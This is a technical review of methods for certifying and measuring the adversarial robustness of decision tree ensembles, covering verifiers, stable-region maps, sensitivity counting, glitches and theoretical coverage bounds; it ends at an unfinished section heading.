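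*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) introduced Veritas, which works well under strict time limits. Veritas chooses a leaf from one tree at a time, always extending the most promising partial combination. It ranks combinations by adding the values of the chosen leaves to the quick per-tree bound for the remaining trees. On trees D and E, the initial bound is +2. If Veritas chooses D's leaf with x₁ at most 4, only E's −2 leaf is still compatible, and the bound falls to −1. D's other leaf also gives −1, so the proof takes two steps.

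### The scale of recent verifiers

These methods from 2016 to 2021 still underlie current work. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos ran Kantchelian and colleagues' program with SCIP, an open-source solver, on forests of 5 to 125 trees of depth 3 to 9. Running time grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees.

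Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, improved the integer program enough to handle 800 trees of depth 8. Instead of certifying a single prediction, their tool, SViM, checks whether any two inputs that differ only in certain chosen features, such as a protected attribute, get different labels. That search is harder in one respect, because neither input is known in advance, whereas a verifier for a single prediction can discard every leaf outside the radius. The result therefore suggests that certifying single predictions is feasible for models of this size, but doesn't measure this directly. For single inputs, Varshney and colleagues still name Veritas as the state of the art.

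A developer who can choose the model may avoid the hard problem. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues train ensembles in a restricted form that a verifier can check in polynomial time.

### When the attacker has one budget for all features

In L2 distance, unlike L-infinity, changes to different features draw on the same budget. Wang and colleagues show that this makes even stumps hard to verify. Crossing a threshold uses some of the attacker's budget and moves the score by some amount, so finding the best attack is a knapsack problem, like choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Exact verification of stumps is NP-complete for every Lp distance with p strictly between 0 and infinity. For L0 it is easy again, because the best attack simply changes the features that can each do the most damage, up to the number allowed.

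Under L2 distance, overlap in pairs also no longer guarantees that the attacker can reach a common point. In the three-tree forest at (8, 6), the attacker has to raise x₁ above 9 and lower x₂ to 5. Each move has length 1, but their combined L2 length is 1.41. At an L2 radius of 1.2, the attacker can reach either leaf, and the leaves' boxes overlap, but the overlap is out of reach. A verifier that checked only pairs would fail to certify this prediction. Wang and colleagues extend the method of merging trees to distances such as L2.

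An L-infinity certificate at radius r also holds for L2 at the same radius, because a change within L2 radius r moves no feature by more than r. It guarantees nothing for L0 changes, which can set the changed features to any value. For example, the forest is stable at (8, 6) for an L-infinity radius of 1, but changing only x₂, from 6 to 4, flips the prediction.

### More than two classes

A classifier with several classes computes a score for each and predicts the class with the highest score. Most verifiers compare two classes at a time. This is correct for stability because the prediction can change only if another class outscores the current one, and the verifier checks each of the others.

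The approach can fail when the question is whether an attacker can obtain one particular class, such as "harmless" from a detector that distinguishes several kinds of malware. That class must beat all the others at the same input. Devos and colleagues give an example of a forest that scores classes 0, 1 and 2 as 15, 6 and 18 at one input and as 16, 20 and 8 at another. Class 0 beats class 1 at the first input and class 2 at the second, but there is no input where it beats both. A verifier that solves each comparison separately finds an input where class 0 wins that comparison, so it may wrongly report that the attack is possible.

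On six real datasets, the separate comparisons left between 7% and 30% of such questions unresolved for boosted trees, and between 9% and 27% for random forests. Devos and colleagues describe these as incorrect results of robustness checking, but the comparisons can only miss a certificate, not produce a false one, because the attack is impossible if even one comparison shows that the target class can never win. To resolve more of these questions, they extend Veritas to consider all classes at once. For boosted trees on MNIST, this took 0.84 seconds per question on average, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for the separate comparisons.

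### From the proof to the software that runs

These proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers store them with a limited number of digits. Verifiers can also have bugs. Both problems have produced false certificates for neural networks.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines the certifier that Leino and colleagues wrote for their globally robust networks. One bug made it underestimate how sensitive a network was. Tobler and colleagues exploited this by rescaling the weights of an ordinary digit classifier. The certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another bug made it certify any output in which all classes had equal scores. Tobler and colleagues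 wrote a replacement that calculates with exact fractions, and proved the code itself correct.

Even that replacement assumed that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that it can issue false certificates for networks that run in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. For normally trained networks, the false certificates occurred only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search around ordinary test images at standard radii found none. Murray then put a huge constant in one layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it magnifies the rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of the 9,549 test images that the certifier approved.

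Rounding errors can occur in far fewer places in tree ensembles. A threshold test compares two stored numbers without rounding, and *FLInt* (2022) proves that a processor can do this correctly with integer operations. *Fast Inference of Tree Ensembles on ARM Devices* (2023) points out that the only arithmetic in an ensemble is the sum of the leaf values. A single tree with labels in its leaves therefore has no rounding error once the input is stored.

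Storing the input can cause an error, however. The nearest 32-bit number to 10.0000001 is 10, so software that stores inputs in 32 bits labels (10.0000001, 6) as −1, while the running example tree labels it +1 in exact arithmetic. Subtracting the largest possible storage error, here less than a millionth, from the certified radius accounts for this. If the software also rescales the features before passing them to the trees, the largest possible rounding error from rescaling needs to be subtracted too.

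The computed sum of the trees' outputs can depend on the order of addition, which matters when the total is close to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Murray's trick should therefore work on boosted trees too. A dishonest supplier could add one tree that always outputs a huge number and another that always outputs its negative, so that rounding distorts the outputs of the trees added between them. An honest supplier's model has modest leaf values, and its rounding errors do not pass through further layers, so a verifier can require the total to differ from zero by at least a small margin.

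A verifier can also copy the deployed model's arithmetic. VoTE, the verifier from *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), uses 32-bit numbers and adds up the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees, to match the libraries scikit-learn and CatBoost. Other libraries divide first, and a verifier for them would have to do the same. Some devices run a converted model that uses only whole numbers. *InTreeger* (2025) finds that its conversion is less precise than 32-bit arithmetic for forests of more than 256 trees, so a deployer should certify the converted model rather than the original.

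Programming errors can make a certificate wrong. Ties also need care, because forests in which each tree casts one whole vote often produce exact ties. In one of silva's counterexamples, a forest gives an image of a 7 equal scores for 2 and 7. Whether the prediction has changed depends on how the deployed software breaks ties.

Ranzato and Zanella also compared silva with VoTE on models they trained with the same settings. The two verifiers' robustness figures differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, which Ranzato and Zanella could not explain. The models were not identical, so both verifiers may be correct. A deployer can check a reported counterexample by running the model on it, but no single run can confirm a certificate. Testing the deployed software on many points inside the certified box, especially near its corners and the thresholds that cross it, can at least expose a false certificate.

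## Can the stable region be mapped without test data?

The verifiers described so far check the area around a given input, but a map of the stable region S_r must cover every possible input. Drawing the map requires only the model and the threat model, because the split thresholds determine where the label can change. The input distribution P is needed only to calculate what fraction of inputs fall inside the region.

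### Pairs of boxes

Calzavara and colleagues build such a map from symbolic attacks. A symbolic attack consists of a box of original inputs, the box an attacker can move them to, and the cost of the move. In their threat model, each feature has a range of allowed changes and a cost, and the attacker has a budget. If every feature costs 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker change any one feature, and a budget equal to the number of features gives the usual L-infinity attacker.

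In the running example tree, the attacker can change one feature by at most 1. The analysis starts at the root with the set of all inputs and no features changed, then passes boxes down the tree, tracking how many features the attacker has changed. An input can reach the left child if x₁ is already at most 10, which requires no change, or if x₁ is between 10 and 11 and the attacker lowers it to 10 or less, which requires one change. One level further down, the leaf for x₂ at most 5 has three entries: inputs that belong there anyway, inputs whose x₂ the attacker lowers, and inputs whose x₁ the attacker lowers. There is no entry for changing both features because the attacker can change only one.

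The analysis then compares leaves with different labels. The upper left leaf labels every input with x₁ at most 10 and x₂ above 5 as −1. By raising x₁, the attacker can push any input with x₁ between 9 and 10 and x₂ at most 8 into a leaf labelled +1. These two sets overlap where x₁ is between 9 and 10 and x₂ is between 5 and 8, so the analysis marks that box as unstable.

Calzavara and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound, meaning that every unstable input lies in at least one marked box. Every input outside the marked boxes is therefore stable, even in regions that contain no test inputs.

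### The running example at radius 1

The analysis marks six boxes. Suppose inputs are uniform over the rectangle with x₁ from 0 to 20 and x₂ from 0 to 12, which has area 240.

| Marked box | Label | Change that flips it | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 10, 4 < x₂ ≤ 5 | +1 | raise x₂ | 10 |
| x₁ ≤ 10, 5 < x₂ ≤ 6 | −1 | lower x₂ | 10 |
| 9 < x₁ ≤ 10, 5 < x₂ ≤ 8 | −1 | raise x₁ | 3 |
| 10 < x₁ ≤ 11, 5 < x₂ ≤ 8 | +1 | lower x₁ | 3 |
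| x₁ > 10, 7 < x₂ ≤ 8 | +1 | raise x₂ | 10 |
| x₁ > 10, 8 < x₂ ≤ 9 | −1 | lower x₂ | 10 |

The areas add up to 46, but this counts two unit squares twice. One has x₁ between 9 and 10 and x₂ between 5 and 6, where either change flips the label. The other has x₁ between 10 and 11 and x₂ between 7 and 8. The unstable area is therefore 44 out of 240, or 18.3%, so coverage is 81.7%.

An attacker who can change both features at once can also flip the prediction in two squares at the corners of the step, such as the one containing (9.5, 8.5). This raises the unstable area to 46, as found earlier for the L-infinity attacker, and lowers coverage to 80.8%. For this tree, changing the second feature at the same time hardly helps the attacker. Changing the radius affects coverage more, as the full coverage curve in the next section shows.

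### From one tree to a forest

An attack that flips a forest's prediction must change the output of at least one tree, so Calzavara and colleagues collect the symbolic attacks of all the trees as candidates and test each one against the whole forest. If more than half of the trees certainly vote for the same label both before and after the attack, the prediction is stable there and they discard the candidate. If the forest certainly gives one label before the attack and the other after it, they keep the candidate on the map. Otherwise, they split the box near a threshold and test each piece the same way.

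In the three-tree forest from earlier, tree A is the running example, tree B tests x₁ against 9, and tree C tests x₂ against 4. In one of tree A's candidates, x₁ is at most 10 and the attacker lowers x₂ from between 5 and 6 to between 4 and 5. Trees A and C both vote −1 before the move. Afterwards A votes +1 and C still votes −1, so the result depends on B. The procedure splits the box at x₁ = 8 and x₁ = 9. Where x₁ is at most 8, B votes −1, so the procedure discards that piece. Where x₁ is above 9, B votes +1 and the attack succeeds.

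Between 8 and 9 the prediction is stable, because the attacker would have to change both features to flip it. The symbolic attack misses this because its second box includes every point within 1 of the piece in x₁ as well, so B's vote looks uncertain and the piece stays on the map. The forest analysis is sound but incomplete, so its coverage is a lower bound. The user can stop it at any time, since it treats all unresolved candidates as unstable.

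Analyzing a single tree took less than a second, even at depth 15. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, using 20 threads, forests of nine trees of depth 3 took seconds, and forests of 17 such trees took about 16 minutes. In preliminary trials on MNIST, which has 784 features, Calzavara and colleagues saw signs that scale could be a problem. Deployed ensembles often have hundreds of trees, so such a map is currently realistic only for very small models.

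### Resilience

Calzavara and colleagues built the map because they distrust robustness scores measured on a test set. They draw two sets of ten test inputs for the running example tree, with each input in one set close to its counterpart in the other. The tree classifies nine of the ten inputs correctly in each set. Against an attacker who can change the two features by a total of up to 0.75, its robustness is 0.7 on the first set and 0.4 on the second, because more of the second set's inputs happen to lie in the unstable band.

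Resilience is a proposed measure that is stricter than robustness. A model is resilient on an input if it is robust there and stable at every point in a neighbourhood of that input. In the example, the neighbourhood is a box that extends 0.5 in each direction, and resilience is 0.4 on both test sets. To check resilience with the map, a program tests whether the neighbourhood lies entirely inside the mapped stable region.

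Resilience can be checked without a map. If the attacker can change every feature by up to r and the neighbourhood has size ε, resilience is the same as robustness at radius r + ε, which an ordinary verifier can check. If the attacker can change only one feature, the verifier needs to check one box per feature, extended by r + ε in that feature and by ε in the others. The advantage of a map is that, once built, it can be reused to check new test sets with little computation.

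The experiments used four public datasets with features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an attacker who could change one feature by a fixed amount. These are the results for ordinary random forests of nine trees:

| Dataset | Attacker's change | Neighbourhood | Accuracy | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.03 | 0.01 | 74.7% | 65.6% | 61.7–62.3% |
| cod-rna | 0.07 | 0.01 | 76.9% | 67.7% | 60.5–62.5% |
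| breast-cancer | 0.15 | 0.05 | 96.3% | 94.1% | 88.9–93.3% |
| sensorless (motor faults) | 0.20 | 0.03 | 100% | 99.2% | 90.5–94.2% |

Resilience is given as a range because the map provides only a lower bound. For the upper bound, Calzavara and colleagues made 100 artificial test sets by replacing each test input with a random neighbour, then ran an exact verifier on each neighbour. An input is not resilient if any of its neighbours fails. On breast-cancer, the true drop from robustness to resilience could be less than one percentage point, and the rest of the measured drop could come from the map's imprecision. On the other three datasets, at least part of the drop is certainly real.

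The largest drop occurred in a single tree of depth 5 on the sensorless data. The tree was robust on 93.3% of test inputs but resilient on only about 40%, so more than half of the test inputs were robust yet had an unstable point within 0.03. Training against attacks did not always help. On breast-cancer, a tree of depth 5 trained with TREANT, an algorithm that accounts for the attacker, was robust on 94.1% of inputs and resilient on 79.3%.

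The robustness score also varied across the same 100 test sets. For an ordinary forest of seven trees on the diabetes dataset, it ranged from 63.0% to 70.1% with neighbours up to 0.04 away. But that test set has only about 154 inputs, so a fresh sample of the same size would typically shift the score by several points anyway. Some of the problem that resilience addresses is ordinary sampling error, which a larger test set would reduce.

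### Measuring the volume directly

The map can also be summed into a single number, as Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) do for boosted trees in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, using a tool called BoxQTE. An SMT solver looks for pairs of boxes with different labels that lie within the attacker's radius of each other. For each pair, the tool enlarges one box by that radius, and the part of the other box that it overlaps is unstable. In the running example at radius 1, the enlarged lower right box covers x₁ above 9 and x₂ up to 9. It overlaps the upper left box where x₁ is between 9 and 10 and x₂ is between 5 and 9.

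BoxQTE reports lower and upper bounds on the stable share of the volume throughout the computation. If it has examined boxes that make up 60% of the volume and found 10% of the volume to be unstable, the stable share lies between 50% and 90%. It examines the largest boxes first so that the bounds narrow quickly. Zhao and colleagues tested it on models with 50 trees of depth 3, which are larger than the forests that Calzavara and colleagues mapped but still small.

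The tool can also leave out low-confidence predictions. The resulting share describes only the part of the input space where the model makes confident predictions. It probably overstates how much of the whole input space is stable, because predictions near a decision boundary tend to be less confident.

### Counting regions with XCount

Another approach counts regions instead of measuring them. It grew out of SViM's yes-or-no test of whether changing only chosen features can alter the output. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) call this sensitivity in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*. Naik and colleagues point out that we can learn little about a whole model from a single example of sensitivity. Their tool, XCount, estimates how many regions are sensitive.

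XCount represents each region as a list of bits, one per threshold. Each bit is 1 if the feature is below that threshold. In one example, a model has thresholds 3 and 4 on one feature and 2 and 3 on another. A value below a feature's lower threshold is also below its higher one, so each feature has three possible bit patterns instead of four, and the model has nine regions. A region is sensitive if flipping at most d bits of the chosen features changes the model's score by more than a gap G. With d = 1 and G = 80, two of the nine regions are sensitive. They differ in one bit, and their scores are −15 and 70.

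XCount uses decision diagrams to avoid listing the regions one by one. A decision diagram tests the bits in a fixed order and ends at a number, much like a tree, but it stores identical branches only once. Programs can add and subtract whole diagrams, so one diagram can represent the difference between the model's score before and after a change. For a large ensemble, this diagram would not fit in memory, so XCount splits the problem by fixing the bits of the chosen features before and after the change, which removes many branches from every tree.

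The same region can appear in several of these subproblems, so adding their counts would overestimate the total. XCount instead keeps a random sample of the sensitive regions, with duplicates removed, and halves the sampling rate whenever the sample grows too large. If it ends with 5,000 regions at a rate of 1 in 1,024, the estimate is 5.12 million. The user chooses the allowed error and the confidence level. In the experiments, the estimate had to be within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability.

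Naik and colleagues tested XCount and other methods on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using models with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. With 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem, XCount solved 1,552, or 49%. The next best method, an exact general-purpose counter called Ganak, solved 721. Where Ganak gave the exact answer, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds, and the EMBER2024 malware detector can have many times that number.

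### Count, volume and probability

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space, and that a bank could use XCount to show compliance. But XCount counts regions, and 1% of regions may contain almost none of the applicants or nearly all of them.

The running example shows how much the measures can differ. Its thresholds, 10 for x₁ and 5 and 8 for x₂, create six regions. If an attacker may flip one bit of either feature, four of the six have a neighbour with the other label. The table compares the results for two input distributions, each with 95% of inputs spread evenly over one part of the rectangle and the other 5% over all of it. The attacker can again change one feature by at most 1.

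| What is measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Regions with a differently labelled neighbour | 66.7% |
| Unstable volume at radius 1 | 18.3% |
| Unstable inputs, if 95% have x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ ≤ 4 | 0.9% |
| Unstable inputs, if 95% have x₁ ≤ 10 and 4 < x₂ ≤ 6 | 95.9% |

The count is high because one flipped bit can stand for a change of any size. The input (5, 1) belongs to a sensitive region, although x₂ would have to rise by more than 4 to leave it. The count also depends on thresholds that don't affect the model's predictions. Adding a test of x₂ against 11 with the same label on both sides gives eight regions, four of them still sensitive, so the sensitive share falls from 66.7% to 50%. When Naik and colleagues compared models trained with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty on complexity, they allowed for this by dividing the space using the thresholds of all the models. More regularisation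 generally meant fewer sensitive regions, with hardly any change in accuracy. The count is safer to use for relative comparisons like this than as an absolute limit.

The label doesn't necessarily change in a sensitive region. With a gap of 2, a change in score from 1 to 4 counts as sensitive even though both scores give the same label, while a change from −0.5 to 0.5 flips the label but doesn't count.

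The volume of the stable region equals its probability if inputs are uniform over the whole space, but real inputs hardly ever are. Varshney and colleagues report that earlier sensitivity tools often return examples far from the training data, and they restrict their own search to examples close to it. A map of the stable region can instead be drawn without data and then combined with any distribution, so an outdated estimate of P doesn't make the map itself wrong.

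### Glitches

Some unstable areas lie away from any boundary a designer would expect. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a glitch as a small neighbourhood in which the output swings one way and then back as a single feature increases. In the paper's example, an admissions model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. The paper measures a glitch by dividing the smaller of the two swings by the distance between the outer points.

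A glitch removes more of the stable region than the glitch itself covers. Suppose a model with one feature gives the wrong label on an interval of width 0.01. At radius 1, every input within 1 of that interval is unstable, so the glitch removes a stretch of length 2.01. An extremely narrow glitch would still remove a stretch of length just over 2.

Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Their tool, Vikriti, searches the whole input space with an integer program, and it found glitches in almost every published model they examined, the largest of which had 1,000 trees. Glitches are much rarer than ordinary instability around test inputs. For one model of 60 trees, searches around 2,200 test inputs found 258 cases of instability and 34 glitches. In 35 of the 258 cases, training inputs with different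 labels were nearby, so a change of label was expected.

Their most striking example is a model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant. As a measure of dents in the cell outlines rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 to 0.0539, the predicted likelihood of cancer falls from 80% to 29%, then rises to 71%. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this is an anomaly. But the input also includes a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius, and a standard error cannot be negative. No real patient could have this record, so the example shows a flaw in the model but not that any patient would encounter it.

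Chandra and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that most glitches arise where training data is scarce. If so, glitches would make up a larger fraction of the unstable volume than of the uncovered share u(r).

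## How does coverage fall as the radius grows?

A model's coverage at radius r, C(r), never rises as r grows, because an attacker with a larger radius can still make every smaller change. A claim such as "90% coverage at radius 0.5" gives one point on the curve C(r).

For the running example we can write down the curve. Suppose again that inputs are uniform over the rectangle of area 240 and that the attacker can change one feature by at most r. The unstable boxes along the label boundary now have width r instead of 1. Those along the two horizontal edges have a total area of 40r, and those along the vertical edge have an area of 6r. Two squares of area r² belong to both groups, so

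u(r) = (46r − 2r²)/240

for r up to 3. Coverage is 99% at a radius of about 0.052, 95% at 0.26, 90% at 0.53 and 50% at 3. It reaches zero at 8, where changing x₂ alone can flip any prediction. At small radii the r² term hardly matters, so halving the radius roughly halves the uncovered share.

Coverage at a single radius is not enough to rank two models, because the ranking can reverse as the radius grows. Suppose the only feature is uniform between 0 and 1. Model A gives a different label only between 0.02 and 0.04, and model B switches label once, at 0.5. At radius 0.01, A leaves 4% of inputs uncovered and B leaves 2%. At radius 0.1, A leaves 14% uncovered and B leaves 20%. B covers more inputs at the smaller radius because it has only one switching point. A covers more at the larger radius because its two switching points are close together and near the edge of the data.

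### Adding up the thresholds

The closest published theorem for tree ensembles covers a wider class of models: any yes-or-no function of m simpler classifiers. It appears in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026), which studies u(r) in L2 distance under the name "boundary volume". To change the function's value, an attacker must change the output of at least one of the m classifiers, so the function's boundary volume is at most the sum of theirs.

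They apply this to half-spaces, which are classifiers that cut the input space in two along a flat boundary. A threshold test is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to one feature, and an ensemble's prediction depends only on the answers to its threshold tests. For a tree ensemble the theorem therefore gives

u(r) ≤ the sum, over all split thresholds, of P(the tested feature is within r of the threshold).

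This holds for any input distribution, including one with correlated features. It also holds in L-infinity distance, where no feature can move by more than r either. A test that appears in several trees counts only once.

An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 6 has up to 6,300 tests. If every feature is uniform between 0 and 1, each test adds at most 2r to the sum, so the bound guarantees 99% coverage only up to a radius of about 0.0000008. For an income feature that ranges from £0 to £100,000, that is about 8 pence. If the features are standard normal, each test adds at most 2r/√(2π), or about 0.8r, so the bound guarantees 99% coverage only up to about two millionths of a standard deviation.

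The true radius may be far larger, because the sum counts every input near a threshold, even if the input never meets that test. We can leave some of these inputs out. If a change alters a tree's output, the changed input must leave the original path at some test, and that test is on the original path. It is therefore enough to count, for each test, the inputs that reach it and lie within r of its threshold. For the running example, the bounds compare with the exact curve as follows:

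| Radius | Exact coverage | Lower bound, tests on the input's own path | Lower bound, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 90.6% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
| 1 | 81.7% | 73.3% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 46.7% | 13.3% |

The gain is larger for deeper trees. A full tree of depth 6 has 63 tests, but each input goes through only six of them. If the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and no path tests the same feature twice, the sum for one tree falls from 126r to 12r. For 100 such trees, the radius at which 99% coverage is assured rises about tenfold, to 0.000008. Lopsided trees need not be much worse. In *Top-down induction of decision trees*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019) define a tree's average depth as the average number of tests that a random input goes through. For yes/no features that are equally likely to take either value, this average is at most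 the base-2 logarithm of the number of leaves, which is 6 for 64 leaves.

A bound that uses only the number of tests can't be much tighter than this. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the sign of the product of many normally distributed features. A tree of depth 6 can compute this for six features by testing each one against zero. Changing the sign of any one feature flips the answer, so every test matters for every input. At a radius of 0.01 standard deviations, 4.69% of inputs are unstable, and the bound is 4.79%. With 100 features, 55% of inputs are unstable at the same radius.

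The shape of the region with a given label can matter more than the number of tests. If a tree gives the positive label in only one leaf, the positive region is a box. Lange and colleagues prove that if the box has m faces and the features are normally distributed, u(r) grows at most in proportion to r√(log m), rather than rm. This is because a box with many faces either contains very few inputs or has most of its faces far from the mean, where few inputs lie.

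### Where the thresholds lie

Each term in the sum is the share of inputs near one threshold, so two models with the same number of tests can have very different curves. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) illustrates this with ten points and two possible splits, each on a different feature. One split classifies eight of the points correctly, but every point lies so close to the threshold that an attacker can reduce the accuracy to zero. The other split is more robust because the points lie further from its threshold.

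Trained models show the same effect on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and most are near 0 or 1. Andriushchenko and Hein found that ordinary boosted trees can put thresholds arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so a tiny radius can bring many images within reach of a threshold. The trees they trained to withstand attacks mostly had thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. Their training method tries only thresholds just outside the attacker's reach from some training value, and if several neighbouring thresholds do equally well, it picks the middle of that range.

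### Counting votes

The threshold sum assumes that one changed tree could flip a forest's prediction. Usually many trees have to change, and a second bound accounts for this.

For a given input, let V be the winning label's share of the votes minus one half. Let D be the share of trees whose vote some allowed change can alter. An attacker cannot flip the prediction if D is smaller than V. Now choose any margin m above zero. An unstable input must have either V of at most m or D above m. The average of D over inputs limits how often D can exceed m: if D were above 0.2 on more than a tenth of inputs, its average would be above 0.02. This gives

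u(r) ≤ P(V ≤ m) + (average of D)/m.

Suppose the winning label gets at most 70% of the votes on 10% of inputs, and an attacker can change 2% of the trees per input on average. With m = 0.2, the bound is 0.10 + 0.02/0.2 = 0.20, so coverage is at least 80%.

The average of D is easy to compute because it equals the average uncovered share of the individual trees, and single trees are quick to verify exactly.

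Adding trees weakens the threshold sum but need not weaken the vote bound. Suppose each of the 100 trees has an uncovered share of at most 12r, and the winning label gets more than 60% of the votes on all but 0.5% of inputs. With m = 0.1, coverage is then at least 99% as long as the average of D is at most 0.05%, which holds up to a radius of about 0.00004. This is five times the radius from the threshold sum. With 500 such trees and the same margins, the vote bound's radius would be 25 times the sum's.

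The division by m assumes the worst case, that the changeable trees are concentrated on a few inputs. Trained forests may come close to this case because trees that learn from similar data tend to choose similar thresholds, so a small change to an input near a shared threshold can change many votes at once. A developer who has computed D for each input can skip the division and count the inputs for which D is at least V.

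Even this count can label a stable input unstable, because changing one tree's vote may prevent the attacker from changing another's. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) avoids this problem by using "large-spread" ensembles, in which an attack on several trees splits into one change per tree, each to different features. Under L-infinity distance, the attacker can make all these changes together, so counting votes gives the exact answer.

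A developer can design the forest to limit D against an attacker who can change b features by any amount. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) trains 2b + 1 trees on separate sets of features, so the attacker can affect at most b of them. Most of the trees are then unaffected, but the forest's prediction can still change. With b = 1 there are three trees, and the prediction is certain to hold only if all three agree, because changing one vote can flip a two-to-one result. With 21 trees on separate features and b still 1, 12 votes for the winning label are enough.

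### An upper limit for trees on yes/no features

The bounds so far show that coverage is at least a certain amount. Other theorems show how high it can be. O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues (2005), in *Every decision tree has an influential variable*, prove one for trees whose features are all yes/no. Suppose the features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. The influence of a feature is the probability that flipping it changes the prediction. If p is the share of positive predictions, then

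4p(1 − p) ≤ the sum, over all features, of P(the tree tests the feature) × the feature's influence.

To see why, take two random inputs and follow the tree's path for the first. The features off this path don't affect the first input's label, so we can give them the second input's values. Then we replace the features on the path, one at a time, until we have the second input. If the two inputs have different labels, at least one of these replacements must have changed the label. A feature that the tree rarely tests is rarely on the path, which is why the sum weights each feature's influence by how often the tree tests that feature.

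When both labels are equally common, the left side is 1. The probabilities on the right add up to the average number of tests, which is at most 6 in a tree of depth 6, so some feature must have an influence of at least 1/6. An attacker who flips that feature changes at least a sixth of the predictions, so coverage against one-feature changes is at most 83%. If only 10% of predictions are positive, the left side is 0.36 and coverage is at most 94%.

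The limit is strict for shallow trees but weak for forests, because a single tree that matched a forest's predictions would usually be very deep. A tree with one test has no coverage at a radius of one flip, since flipping the tested feature always flips the prediction. In a forest of 101 such trees, each testing a different feature, one flip can change the prediction only if the vote is 51 to 50. This happens for 15.8% of inputs, so coverage is 84.2%. With 1,001 trees, coverage is 95.0%.

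### The Gaussian limit

When features are normally distributed, the one-test tree is the best model instead of the worst. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) attributes to Sudakov and Tsirelson (1974) and Borell (1975). *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that if regions with the same probability are each extended to include every point within L2 distance r, half-spaces have the smallest extensions.

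Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, let p be the share of positive predictions, and let a be the number for which Φ(a) = p. The inequality says that the positive region together with everything within r of it has probability at least Φ(a + r). Stable negative inputs lie outside this extended region, so they make up at most 1 − Φ(a + r) of all inputs. Extending the negative region in the same way shows that stable positive inputs make up at most 1 − Φ(r − a). Adding the two gives

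C(r) ≤ 2 − Φ(a + r) − Φ(r − a).

When both labels are equally common, a is 0 and the limit is 2 − 2Φ(r). A model can have 99% coverage only up to a radius of about 0.0125 standard deviations, and 95% only up to 0.063. At a radius of one standard deviation, coverage is at most 31.7%. A tree that tests one feature against zero reaches the limit, because it is unstable only on inputs whose tested feature is within r of zero.

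The limit is higher when the model predicts one label more often than the other. If 1% of predictions are positive, 99% coverage is possible up to a radius of about 0.18, but at least about 40% of the positive predictions are unstable at that radius.

The limit is the same for 2 features as for 2,000. With 100 standard normal features, two random inputs are typically about 14 apart in L2 distance, but if both labels are equally common, no model can be stable on more than 4.6% of inputs at radius 2. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that contains half of the probability.

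The limit also applies in L-infinity distance, where the attacker is at least as strong at the same radius. The one-test tree still reaches the limit, but a model that relies on many features can fall far short of it. One example is a model that returns the sign of the sum of 100 features, which a large ensemble can approximate. An L-infinity attacker can shift all 100 features in the same direction, so at a radius of 0.01, about 8% of inputs are unstable, compared with 0.8% for the one-test tree.

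*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) draws on results showing that a region close to the isoperimetric limit must be close to a half-space. A model with nearly the maximum coverage must therefore behave almost like a single cut. The tree that multiplies six features is far from a single cut, and its coverage drops to 99% at a radius of 0.0021, a sixth of the maximum radius for that coverage. If the correct labels really depend on the signs of all six features, an accurate model can't avoid this loss of coverage.

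The limit extends to some other distributions. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) generalises the inequality to normal distributions with correlated features, and to every Lp distance with p ≥ 2. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) cites a theorem that, for a class of symmetric distributions with independent features, a single cut through the middle of one feature gives the smallest boundary of any region containing half of the probability. That theorem covers only the start of the curve, where r is close to zero.

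### What coverage costs in accuracy

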